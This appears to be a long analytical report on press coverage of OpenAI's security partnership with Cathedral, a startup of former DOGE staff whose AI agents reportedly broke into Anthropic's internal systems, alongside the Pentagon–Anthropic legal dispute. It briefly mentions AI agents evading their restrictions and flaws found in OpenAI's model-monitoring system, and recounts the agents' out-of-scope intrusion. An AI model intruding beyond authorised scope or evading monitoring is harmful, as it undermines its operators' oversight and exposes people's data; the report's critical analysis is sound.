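Gizmodo's headline of 26 October used the word "claims", but coverage eight days later reported the hack as fact. The later wording is better on the narrow question of access, because the Post's original report already included Anthropic's confirmation. Gizmodo needed "claims" only for the 12 hours. The coverage also went from saying that a startup hacked Anthropic in October to saying that its founders did in November, which is a less welcome change.

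The article itself is much more careful, though not neutral. Wright calls Cathedral "shadowy" and its website "comically minimalist", and the long final paragraph is about the founders' careers and Elez's resignation. It is the only one of the nine articles that lets a reader judge whether Cathedral was a sensible choice, because it includes Graham's post disputing the 12 hours and the scope. None of the nine mentions Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral hadn't fully disclosed what it did inside the company's systems, which is probably the objection OpenAI should care about most.

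These observations are about framing, meaning what a story puts first and how it names the people in it. Headlines are good evidence of what editors wanted to stress, but not of whether readers concluded that OpenAI had hired four former DOGE staff or had rewarded them for attacking a competitor. Finding that out would take a survey of readers, and none has appeared.

### What the first stories got wrong

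The clearest errors in the first wave of coverage were about the bounties. Wright wrongly guessed that the fourfold increase might be the March 2025 rise to $100,000. Pogorelec had published the new amounts nine hours earlier, quoting a second OpenAI post that the first one links to.

EconoTimes had less excuse, because it published almost fifteen hours after Pogorelec's article. It reported that OpenAI had announced the increase "without stating the new amounts or when the changes will take effect". That may be true of the post about the security sprint, but by then OpenAI had published the second post, which gave the amounts and applied the new ranges to reports already waiting for an award. EconoTimes' headline also says OpenAI is "detailing" its sprint, which doesn't fit an article that lists missing details and ends by noting that there is no start date.

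Schock correctly concluded that the fourfold increase probably applied to the ordinary grades below the maximum, since earlier reports had already given the maximum as $100,000. The same fact had misled Wright. Schock labelled this conclusion as the site's own reading, which OpenAI had not confirmed, and Pogorelec's figures largely support it. Punto Informatico gave the most exact figure for the new maximum, $171,925, which it calculated from the bonuses. The other outlets rounded this to $172,000.

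There were smaller slips:

- webindia123's headline has OpenAI partnering with "security firms". OpenAI did write of "security partners" in the plural, but the story names only Cathedral.
- Schock wrote that anyone who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days would get the difference in pay. OpenAI's offer was for bounties it had awarded in those 30 days, and some of the reports behind them could be much older.
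- Wright has Elez resigning from DOGE and then, in the next sentence, calls him "the fired staffer".

The Chinese brief dates OpenAI's statement to 3 November, which is probably correct in Beijing time. Beijing is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in November, so a post published in San Francisco after 8 am on the 2nd appeared on the 3rd in China.

The omissions matter far more than these mistakes, none of which changes what a reader would think about Cathedral. None of the nine articles contains an interview with anyone at OpenAI or Cathedral about the partnership, and the only question Wright mentions asking OpenAI was about the bounty. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about pay, access, vetting or the other terms that OpenAI left out. The eight articles that mention the partnership rely on OpenAI's description of it, so together they are no better evidence than OpenAI's post alone.

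### Reuters on the staff warnings

The most substantial reporting on OpenAI's security that week covered years of warnings from the company's own staff rather than the partnership. Reuters published the investigation on 3 November, and it is available on AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

The story opens with a case from October. OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with planting it. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters. Several former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised that OpenAI had found the device.

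Reuters' sources said that staff began taking concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that OpenAI's controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get sensitive information fairly easily.

Their main example was the "monorepo", a single repository of most of OpenAI's code, which let staff look into projects they didn't work on. The repository was dense and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. EconoTimes' summary adds that the sources said nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where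 OpenAI tested its models.

The number of sources varies from claim to claim:

- Five people described the warnings, the monorepo and the use of GitHub and Slack.
- Two said that OpenAI had begun to change its approach, and that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of securing its internal systems.
- One said that Sottiaux moved a quarter of the "production engineers" onto security work in August.
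- Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, is the one named critic. DePue wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Reuters cites five people, a solid number for this kind of story, and it put their concerns to the company. One claim rests on a single source, but it has some support because OpenAI says that 25% of its product engineers joined its last security sprint. The source's figure and OpenAI's probably describe the same sprint, which would then have begun around August. But Reuters doesn't name the five, and former employees may have grievances or out-of-date knowledge, so their account is better evidence about OpenAI in 2022 than in November 2026.

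OpenAI responded mostly by describing its current security. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". OpenAI also told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In the reported reply, it did not deny that employees gave the warnings. One of Reuters' sources agrees that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, so both accounts could be largely right.

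EconoTimes combined this story with the partnership under the headline "OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings". It gives the two dates, 2 and 3 November, and describes the sprint and then the warnings, but it connects them only with the "as" in the headline and doesn't claim that one led to the other. Nothing it attributes to Reuters concerns Cathedral. Still, readers tend to assume that two events in one headline are connected, and many probably took the sprint for a response to the warnings, or to the news that Reuters was about to report them.

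Other outlets mentioned different events in connection with the partnership. Wright described it as following the panic over the PHP flaws. webindia123 linked it to worries about AI agents getting around the restrictions placed on them, and Punto Informatico linked it to flaws that researchers had recently found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its models. OpenAI had referred only to "recent incidents across the industry", which left writers free to choose different incidents. Any of these may have contributed, but none of the articles has evidence of what prompted OpenAI to partner with Cathedral.

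EconoTimes missed how the Reuters story bears on the partnership. Cathedral says its agents read Slack messages at Anthropic after getting in through other companies' business software. If OpenAI still keeps research notes on Slack, it had a good technical reason to want Cathedral's help, because Cathedral's one well-known success is directly relevant to a weakness that OpenAI's own staff complained about.

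The same story is also a reason for caution. The staff's main complaint was that too many people inside OpenAI could see too much, and the partnership adds people from another company. Testing from outside would add little to that risk, but access to the monorepo would add a lot. OpenAI hasn't said whether Cathedral's researchers will have that access.

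## What experts, officials and the public said

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI, Cathedral and the press seems to have commented publicly on the partnership. Searches turned up no statement from Anthropic, Elon Musk, a named security researcher, a member of Congress, or a current or former employee of an AI lab. Searches also turned up no substantial discussion on X, Reddit, the programmers' forum Hacker News or the link-sharing site Digg. Search engines cover social media badly, so some posts surely exist. But reporters like to quote well-known people, and none of the news stories compared earlier quotes an outsider's opinion.

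The only endorsement came from Kliger, who runs Cathedral, in the statement that OpenAI published with its announcement. Logan Graham was responding to Cathedral's claims about the intrusion when he used the phrase "unusual and out of scope", but Wright's article quotes it just before describing the partnership, so readers could think that Anthropic had objected to the partnership. Anthropic was probably not pleased that Cathedral was working with a rival, but it had a good reason to keep quiet, since any comment would have revived a story about its own security.

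The silence has some ordinary explanations and doesn't mean that people approved. OpenAI announced the partnership the day before the US midterm elections, when members of Congress were busy. Most early stories mentioned neither DOGE nor the intrusion, so their readers had little to react to. Security experts had little to assess because OpenAI published almost none of the terms.

### Complaints about other things

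In September, senators sent OpenAI separate requests for information about AI agents' breach of the company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Two days before the partnership became public, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed.

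Both requests came before the partnership, so neither is a reaction to it, but the Democrats' letter does suggest how they might have judged it. OpenAI chose Cathedral, controls its access and can decide what to publish, so Cathedral's work is not independent oversight in any normal sense, and OpenAI hasn't claimed that it is.

The lab staff warnings that EconoTimes summarised from Reuters concerned OpenAI's own practices, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. An Anthropic employee who resigned in September came closer to the subject. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he accused Anthropic on X of a reckless gamble and argued that nobody should launch this kind of technology from a private company's Slack. He wrote this weeks before the public knew about the intrusion, though it reads almost like a comment on Cathedral's access to Anthropic's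 Slack messages.

### The official and the "bunch of kids"

A senior Trump administration official told the Washington Post anonymously, in response to the intrusion, that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, then "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". Tangermann put the remark directly under the headline.

凤凰网 reported that the official was shocked at how little time it took to get into the sensitive systems of a company that controls something close to weapons-grade nuclear material. The official added that Cathedral's report had raised national security concerns inside the government.

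The official's comment is decent evidence that at least one senior person in the government found the intrusion alarming, since the Post's reporters know who the official is and presumably checked the person's position. But it is poor evidence of what Chinese hackers can do, because in the published accounts the official cites no intelligence and only infers their abilities from Cathedral's success.

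The inference is weak. "A bunch of kids" makes Cathedral sound easy to match, but the company had raised $160 million and its founders had strong engineering records. Anthropic's bug bounty had also invited outsiders to look for flaws, while a foreign spy has no such invitation and has to avoid detection for much longer.

Still, the conclusion is probably right, and may even be too mild. Chinese hackers stole records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, in a breach discovered in 2015. Johnson (2025), in *Cybersecurity, government experts are aghast at security failures in DOGE takeover*, describes it as among the worst federal security breaches ever. Those hackers didn't need Cathedral to show them that an organisation's personnel data is vulnerable.

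The nuclear comparison is more misleading. If it fits anything Anthropic has, it fits model weights, which Anthropic says Cathedral's agents didn't reach. The official was shocked by how little time it took to find a way to salaries, transcripts and staff messages. That is weak evidence of how long an attacker would need to copy a model.

The official may also have had reasons to play up the intrusion. The official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral, so the alarming account of its work came from inside one of its customers. The administration also had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. A month before the Post's story, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by people around Trump to cast Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism".

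*Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) relays a Post report that Trump and Amodei had dinner on 27 September, their first one-on-one meeting after months of tension, so relations were not uniformly bad. Because the official is unnamed, readers can't tell whether that person belonged to a faction that wanted to hurt Anthropic, worked with Cathedral, or was simply worried. They also can't tell whether the official had read the whole report or only heard about it.

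The remark is of very little use for judging the partnership. The official made it a week before OpenAI's announcement, and it could support either side. Someone frightened by how easily Cathedral got in might want every lab to work with the company, or might want fewer labs to give it access.

Tangermann writes that "experts" saw a glaring gap in how AI developers manage their software suppliers, but coverage of the intrusion names only one outside expert, Alex Stamos, and he made that criticism of Anthropic. Nobody has reported what he thinks of OpenAI's choice.

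### Why posts and comments can't stand in for a poll

No poll about the partnership or the intrusion has turned up. Online posts would be a bad substitute, even in large numbers, because angry people are more likely to post. Suppose a million people read about the partnership and split evenly for and against. If one opponent in 100 writes a post but only one supporter in 500 does, there will be 5,000 hostile posts and 1,000 friendly ones. About 83% of the posts will be hostile, although only half of those readers are opposed.

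Each site distorts public opinion in its own way. Hacker News mostly attracts programmers, and X's ranking determines which posts people see and answer. Some accounts belong to bots, and some people post many times. Comment counts depend on moderation and on how prominently a site displays the article. A saved copy of Wright's article shows no comments, though its headline seems likely to provoke some, but people may have commented after the copy was saved.

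A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen American adults would include people who don't post online, and its margin of error would be about three percentage points. But most of those adults have probably never heard of Cathedral, so their answers would depend on how the question described it. Calling it "a cybersecurity startup" would probably produce quite different answers from calling it "a company founded by former DOGE staff".

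A pollster could measure how much the DOGE connection matters to people by giving each description to a random half of the sample and comparing the answers. With 500 people in each half, a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

### Four objections nobody has put their name to

Critics could make at least four serious objections to OpenAI's choice of Cathedral, based on public facts about the company and its founders. No named person seems to have made any of them about the partnership itself. The table gives the closest statement or report to each objection.

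| Objection | Nearest public criticism or report | Its actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| The partnership rewards a firm that a rival accuses of breaking bounty rules | Anthropic, October 2026 | The intrusion |
| Some DOGE staff handled sensitive government data carelessly | Security experts and Democrats in Congress, February 2025 | DOGE's access to federal systems |
| A co-founder resigned from DOGE over racist posts | The Wall Street Journal's report on Marko Elez, February 2025 | His position at DOGE |
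| A company with offensive plans gets a close view of a lab's defences | None found | None |

OpenAI has not publicly answered any of these criticisms. Its only stated reason for choosing Cathedral is that the firm's researchers bring "differentiated expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses". Most of the replies below are therefore arguments that a defender of the partnership could make.

### Rewarding a firm accused of breaking the rules

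Bug bounties depend on trust, because a company can't watch every researcher. If a firm ignores a bounty's scope, gets national press and then wins a well-known partner, other researchers may conclude that the rules are optional. OpenAI should care about this more than most companies, because it runs its own bug bounty and had just raised the rewards.

In Cathedral's defense, Anthropic's accusation is unproven, and its complaint about scope is open to dispute under the published rules. Cathedral also found a real problem and reported it. Criminals and spies ignore scope limits, and a tester that examined only Anthropic's own products would have missed this important weakness.

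The word "rewards" may also imply the wrong order of events. Two companies rarely agree on a security test in a week, so OpenAI could well have been talking to Cathedral before the Post's story appeared, and perhaps before the intrusion. In that case the partnership wasn't a reward for the intrusion, although OpenAI still went ahead with it after Anthropic's complaints became public.

These replies answer the complaint about scope fairly well, since OpenAI can settle that for its own systems with a clear contract. They are much less effective against Anthropic's other charge, that Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done. A tester that doesn't fully disclose its actions is a problem under any contract. OpenAI could have asked to see Cathedral's records of the intrusion before signing. If it did, it could answer most of this objection by saying so.

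Cathedral says its agents reached Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, and its researchers will now work beside the staff of Anthropic's main competitor. This related concern seems to have gone unnoticed. Nothing suggests that Cathedral has passed anything on or that OpenAI has asked it to. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers to keep such data, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably be alarmed to find that the company held a rival's trade secrets. But Cathedral's researchers may still remember what they saw, so a sensible contract would forbid them to discuss it.

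### DOGE's record with sensitive data

The criticism of DOGE's data security began within weeks of its creation. On 4 February 2025 Johnson reported that security experts, good-government groups and Democrats were alarmed at its access to federal computer systems, and that some of them compared it to a data breach in progress. Two systems worried them most:

- The Treasury's payment system handles more than $6 trillion a year, including Social Security, tax refunds and federal salaries. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Treasury secretary about a "security and management failure".
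- OPM holds records on tens of millions of current and former federal workers. Employees there sued the government, claiming that Musk had installed a private server without any security vetting.

Representatives Gerry Connolly and Shontel Brown wrote that the administration's actions at OPM showed, at best, "gross negligence, severe incompetence" and a disregard for the security of government data. A former federal security worker, speaking anonymously for fear of reprisals, told Johnson that the affected systems had "become untrusted". Without independent oversight and logs of what DOGE staff did, nobody could confirm what they had looked at or changed.

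The White House replied that DOGE staff had "read-only" access, meaning they could look at files but not alter them. Wired, however, reported that Marko Elez, then a 25-year-old former employee of Musk's and now one of Cathedral's founders, had administrative access to the Treasury system.

A defender of the partnership can fairly say that most of this criticism concerned DOGE as an organisation. Senior officials, not the young engineers, decided which systems staff would enter and how fast. Many of the critics were also political opponents of the administration, and they were speaking when DOGE was about two weeks old and the facts were still coming out. It would be unfair to hold every complaint about DOGE against Kliger, Farritor and Stein without evidence of what each of them did. This defence is weaker for Elez, because the Wired report was specifically about him.

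OpenAI is in a much better position than a career Treasury official was, because it invited Cathedral's staff and can limit their access, record everything they do and remove them. If it does these things, the DOGE record matters less. The critics' complaint about missing logs resembles Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure, since in both cases the owner of the data couldn't be sure what outsiders had done with it. Both allegations are disputed and don't prove a habit, but they are enough reason for OpenAI to keep its own logs rather than rely on Cathedral's.

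### Marko Elez's resignation and return

One of the racist posts that led to Elez's resignation from DOGE, "Normalize Indian hate", was only a few months old at the time, according to Wright. In February 2025, Musk promised to bring Elez back, writing on X, "To err is human, to forgive divine." Coverage of the partnership includes that remark but no comment from Musk on the partnership itself.

Some people will think this should rule out any company Elez helped found. OpenAI's engineers have to work alongside Cathedral's researchers, and an engineer of Indian origin could reasonably object to sharing an office, or even a chat channel, with Elez. OpenAI also named Cathedral in a public announcement, when it could have used the firm quietly or picked another.

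Musk replied by forgiving Elez, and the case for forgiveness has some merit. Elez was 25, and a society in which nobody recovers from vile posts would be harsh. But forgiveness usually follows some sign of regret, and neither Musk's post nor the coverage of the partnership mentions any. A defender could add that Elez's posts have nothing to do with finding software flaws, and that OpenAI hasn't said he will take part in the work.

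That last point would address the concern about colleagues if OpenAI confirmed it. It wouldn't satisfy people who object to the association itself, because a founder normally owns part of the company and gains from its success whether or not he takes part in the work. How much this should count is a moral judgement that more facts about the testing wouldn't settle.

### A close view of the defences

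According to Reuters' sources, Cathedral wants to sell offensive cyber operations to the US government as well as defensive ones. Besides finding flaws at OpenAI, its researchers will probably see which attacks the monitoring misses, how quickly staff respond, and which kinds of repair take longest. They will still know this after the sprint ends, even if OpenAI revokes their passwords.

Even if Cathedral acts in good faith, a foreign intelligence service could try to break into it to steal what it knows about Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Cathedral already knows how to get into some of Anthropic's, or did until Anthropic closed the paths, and it may soon know the weak points of OpenAI's. The company is a few months old, and no outsider has publicly assessed its security.

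Defenders of the partnership can reasonably reply that paying outside attackers is normal, as OpenAI's own bug bounty shows, and that many respected security firms also do offensive work. They can also argue that attackers will study OpenAI's defences whether or not it invites anyone to test them, so refusing all outside help would leave it worse off.

The other reply is that Cathedral has shown it can find real weaknesses in a leading AI lab, which few security firms can demonstrate in public. Cathedral went through third-party business software, so its success is especially relevant if OpenAI still keeps research notes on Slack.

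The first reply justifies outside testing in general, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed this firm, and bug bounty participants don't work beside the engineers. The second gives a reason to choose Cathedral, though it rests on one success. Neither shows that OpenAI needs to give the firm broad access. Cathedral got into Anthropic from outside, so OpenAI could have it attack from outside too, then show its researchers only the systems they had reached.

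## Cathedral's links to the US government

Cathedral's founders used to work for the Trump administration, and the company reportedly now sells to it. Court papers support parts of this account, while other parts rest on unnamed sources. In the table, "documented" means a court record or the person's own account supports the claim, "reported" means a named outlet states it as fact without giving a source, and "anonymous" means the outlet attributes it to unnamed people.

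| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer | Documented, by his own profile |
| Farritor worked at the General Services Administration and Elez at the Treasury | Reported |
| The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about whether it was lawful | Documented |
| Kliger took part in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic | Anonymous, "multiple people" |
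| Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia led Cathedral's funding round and took board seats | Anonymous, two people |
| Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire sit on Cathedral's board | Reported |
| At least three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral | Anonymous, apparently one official |

### The founders' government jobs

Gavin Kliger had the most senior job of the four. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation* that he served on the Pentagon's DOGE team before becoming the department's chief data officer. His own profile lists the job as lasting from December 2025 to April 2026, so he held it for five months at most. A chief data officer normally manages how an organisation stores and shares its data, but Kliger also oversaw the Pentagon's AI strategy, according to *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup*.

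Most public information about the other three comes from Jeans' Reuters story of 22 July, *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*. Luke Farritor oversaw cost-cutting at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. Marko Elez worked at the Treasury, where his access to highly sensitive material worried a judge. Jeans does not name an agency for Jack Stein.

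Jeans also writes that the founding team has "deep ties" to the administration and to national security officials, but doesn't name the officials. Farritor may have learned at GSA how agencies buy things, which would be useful to a company that wants to sell to them. Kliger is the only one of the four known to have had a job involving military AI, and he held it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

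### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and its facts were mostly undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

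In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the military used Claude.

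Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

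On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March. The law defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote the law with hostile outsiders in mind, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services and terrorists.

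GSA and the Treasury, where Farritor and Elez had worked, dropped Anthropic within days. But many other agencies did too, on the president's orders, and there are no reports that either founder was at GSA or the Treasury at the time.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The main events since then are:

- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation.
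- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.
- 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September: the Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case.

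Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's written justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and called the company an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to make military contractors boycott Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

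The Washington court rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas cited Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic can't shut down or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The two rulings contradict each other on whether the government retaliated. They don't quite conflict on the risk of shutdowns, because a model could refuse a task as a result of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

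The September ruling against Anthropic did not overturn Lin's August ruling in its favour, since it concerned a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary and docket of the Washington case, lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

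Anthropic might not get its Pentagon work back even if it wins its case. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department had almost finished replacing Claude for classified work. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to return to Anthropic.

### What Reuters reported about Kliger's part

Jeans wrote that Kliger "was involved in the department's highly publicized legal fight with Anthropic", citing "multiple people familiar with the matter". Jeans didn't name them or say what Kliger did in the dispute.

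"Involved" could mean that Kliger pressed for the blacklisting, advised on how Claude worked, or simply found documents for the lawyers. "Legal fight" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it began with the lawsuits on 9 March, only weeks before Kliger left. If Jeans meant the whole dispute, it overlapped with nearly all of Kliger's time as chief data officer, since Amodei and Michael exchanged their emails between early December and early March. Yildirim later wrote, more broadly, that Kliger was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's "high-profile fallout with Anthropic", but linked only to the Reuters story as a source.

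According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the chief information officer and the under secretary for acquisition jointly recommended the designation, Michael wrote the memo, and Hegseth made the decision. The court's statement of facts doesn't mention Kliger, which is decent evidence that he was not one of the main decision-makers. It is only weak evidence against a lesser role, because a court record mostly shows who signed things. If his job did include AI strategy, it would have been odd for him to have no part in the department's biggest AI dispute.

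### Why his part matters for the intrusion

Kliger was on the opposing side of a bitter dispute with Anthropic before he ran Cathedral, which looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's defences. Readers can reasonably ask whether Cathedral picked Anthropic to retaliate or to help former colleagues. The question is more pressing because the draft report circulated inside the government and one official was eager to discuss it with the Washington Post.

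But a company with no history with Anthropic might well have picked the same target. There are only a few leading AI labs, Anthropic invited outsiders to test its security, and getting in was bound to bring attention to a new security firm. Kliger's past makes a political motive somewhat more likely, but it still isn't the most likely explanation. In its reported complaints, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules and exaggerating, but not of acting on a grudge.

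Cathedral hasn't said whether its agents also tried other labs last autumn. If they tried several and got into only Anthropic, the choice of Anthropic needs no special explanation. The suspicion is stronger if they tried only Anthropic, though a small company might have started with one target.

Hegseth's order would have barred any company doing business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic, presumably including collecting bug bounty payments. A company seeking military contracts could hardly have joined Anthropic's bounty program under that order. Lin blocked the order in March, in a lawsuit that Kliger's former department was contesting, so it was no longer an obstacle by October.

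The intrusion doesn't vindicate the Pentagon either. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude or build in too many limits, whereas Cathedral showed that outsiders could reach salary data and staff messages through other companies' software. Courts also generally judge such decisions on the record the agency had at the time, so an intrusion in October can't do much to justify a designation in March. The intrusion could still hurt Anthropic politically, and the government could cite the findings if it ever made a new designation. The Post's story came out 13 days after Anthropic asked for a rehearing, though no public evidence links the timing of the two.

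### Why it matters for the partnership

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal just as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. People who know this could see the partnership with Cathedral as an alliance between two companies that gained from that dispute. Amodei encouraged a similar view of OpenAI in an internal memo, later leaked, in which he called the safeguards in its Pentagon deal "safety theater".

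That reading overstates how united OpenAI was. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. OpenAI also had a technical reason to want Cathedral, which was to find flaws in its software, and Kliger's part in the Pentagon dispute wouldn't help with that.

Kliger might also help OpenAI in other ways, for example by keeping it on good terms with his former colleagues. Someone at OpenAI may well have thought of this, but any well-connected security firm could offer the same benefit, and there is no evidence that it affected the choice. Kliger's history supports the narrower point that OpenAI should have asked him, before announcing the partnership, what he did in the dispute, because customers and employees were likely to ask OpenAI about it.

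### Investors and board

Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia led the funding round and took board seats. Neither firm responded to its requests for comment. Edwards attributes the same information to three sources, but Reuters cites the third only for the size of the round and the valuation.

Yildirim names the directors as Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, and calls both of them Trump allies. The description is fair, since both men publicly supported Trump's 2024 campaign, but that support doesn't show that they represent him or control Cathedral's work. Directors can replace a chief executive and approve large decisions, but they don't usually choose which systems a security team attacks. The two men may also be a minority of Cathedral's board, whose size is not public.

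Andreessen Horowitz has backed many companies that sell to the military. *One of DOGE's Young Engineers* reports that the firm posted a primer on winning Pentagon contracts in March 2025, and that venture funds put more than $49.1 billion into defence startups that year. In June 2026 the firm led an investment in Special, another startup run by former DOGE staff, which wants to bring DOGE-style cost-cutting to private companies. Cathedral therefore fits a pattern of investment that Andreessen Horowitz would probably have followed even without any interest in Anthropic.

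Cathedral had disclosed no revenue, so its investors were presumably paying in part for the founders' connections. Those connections are also a risk. Jeans noted in July that Cathedral could suffer from changes in the administration, and could face scrutiny of its contracts if Democrats won the House or Senate in November. Work for private companies such as OpenAI would make Cathedral less dependent on one set of politicians, which gives it a good commercial reason to want the partnership.

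### The federal contracts

Three federal agencies reportedly have contracts with Cathedral, or "at least three" according to Tangermann. This claim probably rests on one official who spoke anonymously to the Post. It is more likely true than not, because the official was in a position to know and a false claim about government contracts would be fairly easy to expose.

The published accounts don't include the agencies' names or the contracts' purpose or value. A $50,000 trial and a $50 million programme would both count as a contract. In July, Reuters' sources described government contracts only as something Cathedral planned to win. If three agencies signed within about three months, they moved quickly by federal standards. The speed could reflect the founders' connections, the government's alarm about AI-driven hacking, or the lighter paperwork for small purchases.

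The claim can be checked against USAspending.gov, the government's public database of contracts and grants. An entry there would show the agency, the amount and usually a short description of the work, and would document a claim that is now anonymous. Finding no entry would be much weaker evidence that Cathedral has no government contracts, because the database leaves out classified contracts, covers subcontracts patchily, and shows Pentagon contracts only after about 90 days. A company that plans to sell offensive cyber operations might have its most important contracts among those missing from the database.

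It matters to OpenAI which three agencies have hired Cathedral. If one of them regulates or investigates AI companies, Cathedral would be testing OpenAI's defences while working for an agency with power over OpenAI. The contracts have little to do with the partnership if all three agencies are buying protection for their own office networks.

### What the law restricts

The main federal law on what officials may do after they leave is Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code (18 U.S.C. 207). It is a criminal law, and most of it restricts contact with the government rather than private employment. Three of its rules could apply to Kliger:

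- For life, a former official may not contact federal officials or courts on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, in which the official took a personal and substantial part.
- For two years, a similar ban covers specific matters that were pending under the person's official responsibility during the last year in the job.
- For one year, a former "senior" official may not contact the old department on someone else's behalf to seek official action, whatever the subject.

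Whether Kliger counts as senior depends mainly on his pay, which no report gives. If he does, Section 207's one-year rule bars him until April 2027 from personally asking the Pentagon to give Cathedral a contract. A colleague who was never a senior Pentagon official could ask instead, and the rule would not stop Kliger from advising that colleague in private. A separate 2017 law is stricter and also covers behind-the-scenes lobbying, but it applies only to some former senior Pentagon officials, depending on their rank.

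Section 207 does not cover testing OpenAI's defences at the company's request, because the work involves no attempt to influence a federal official. That would be true even if Kliger had led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The law would become relevant if he approached the Pentagon on OpenAI's behalf, for example about a contract he had worked on or, in the first year after leaving government, about almost any official decision.

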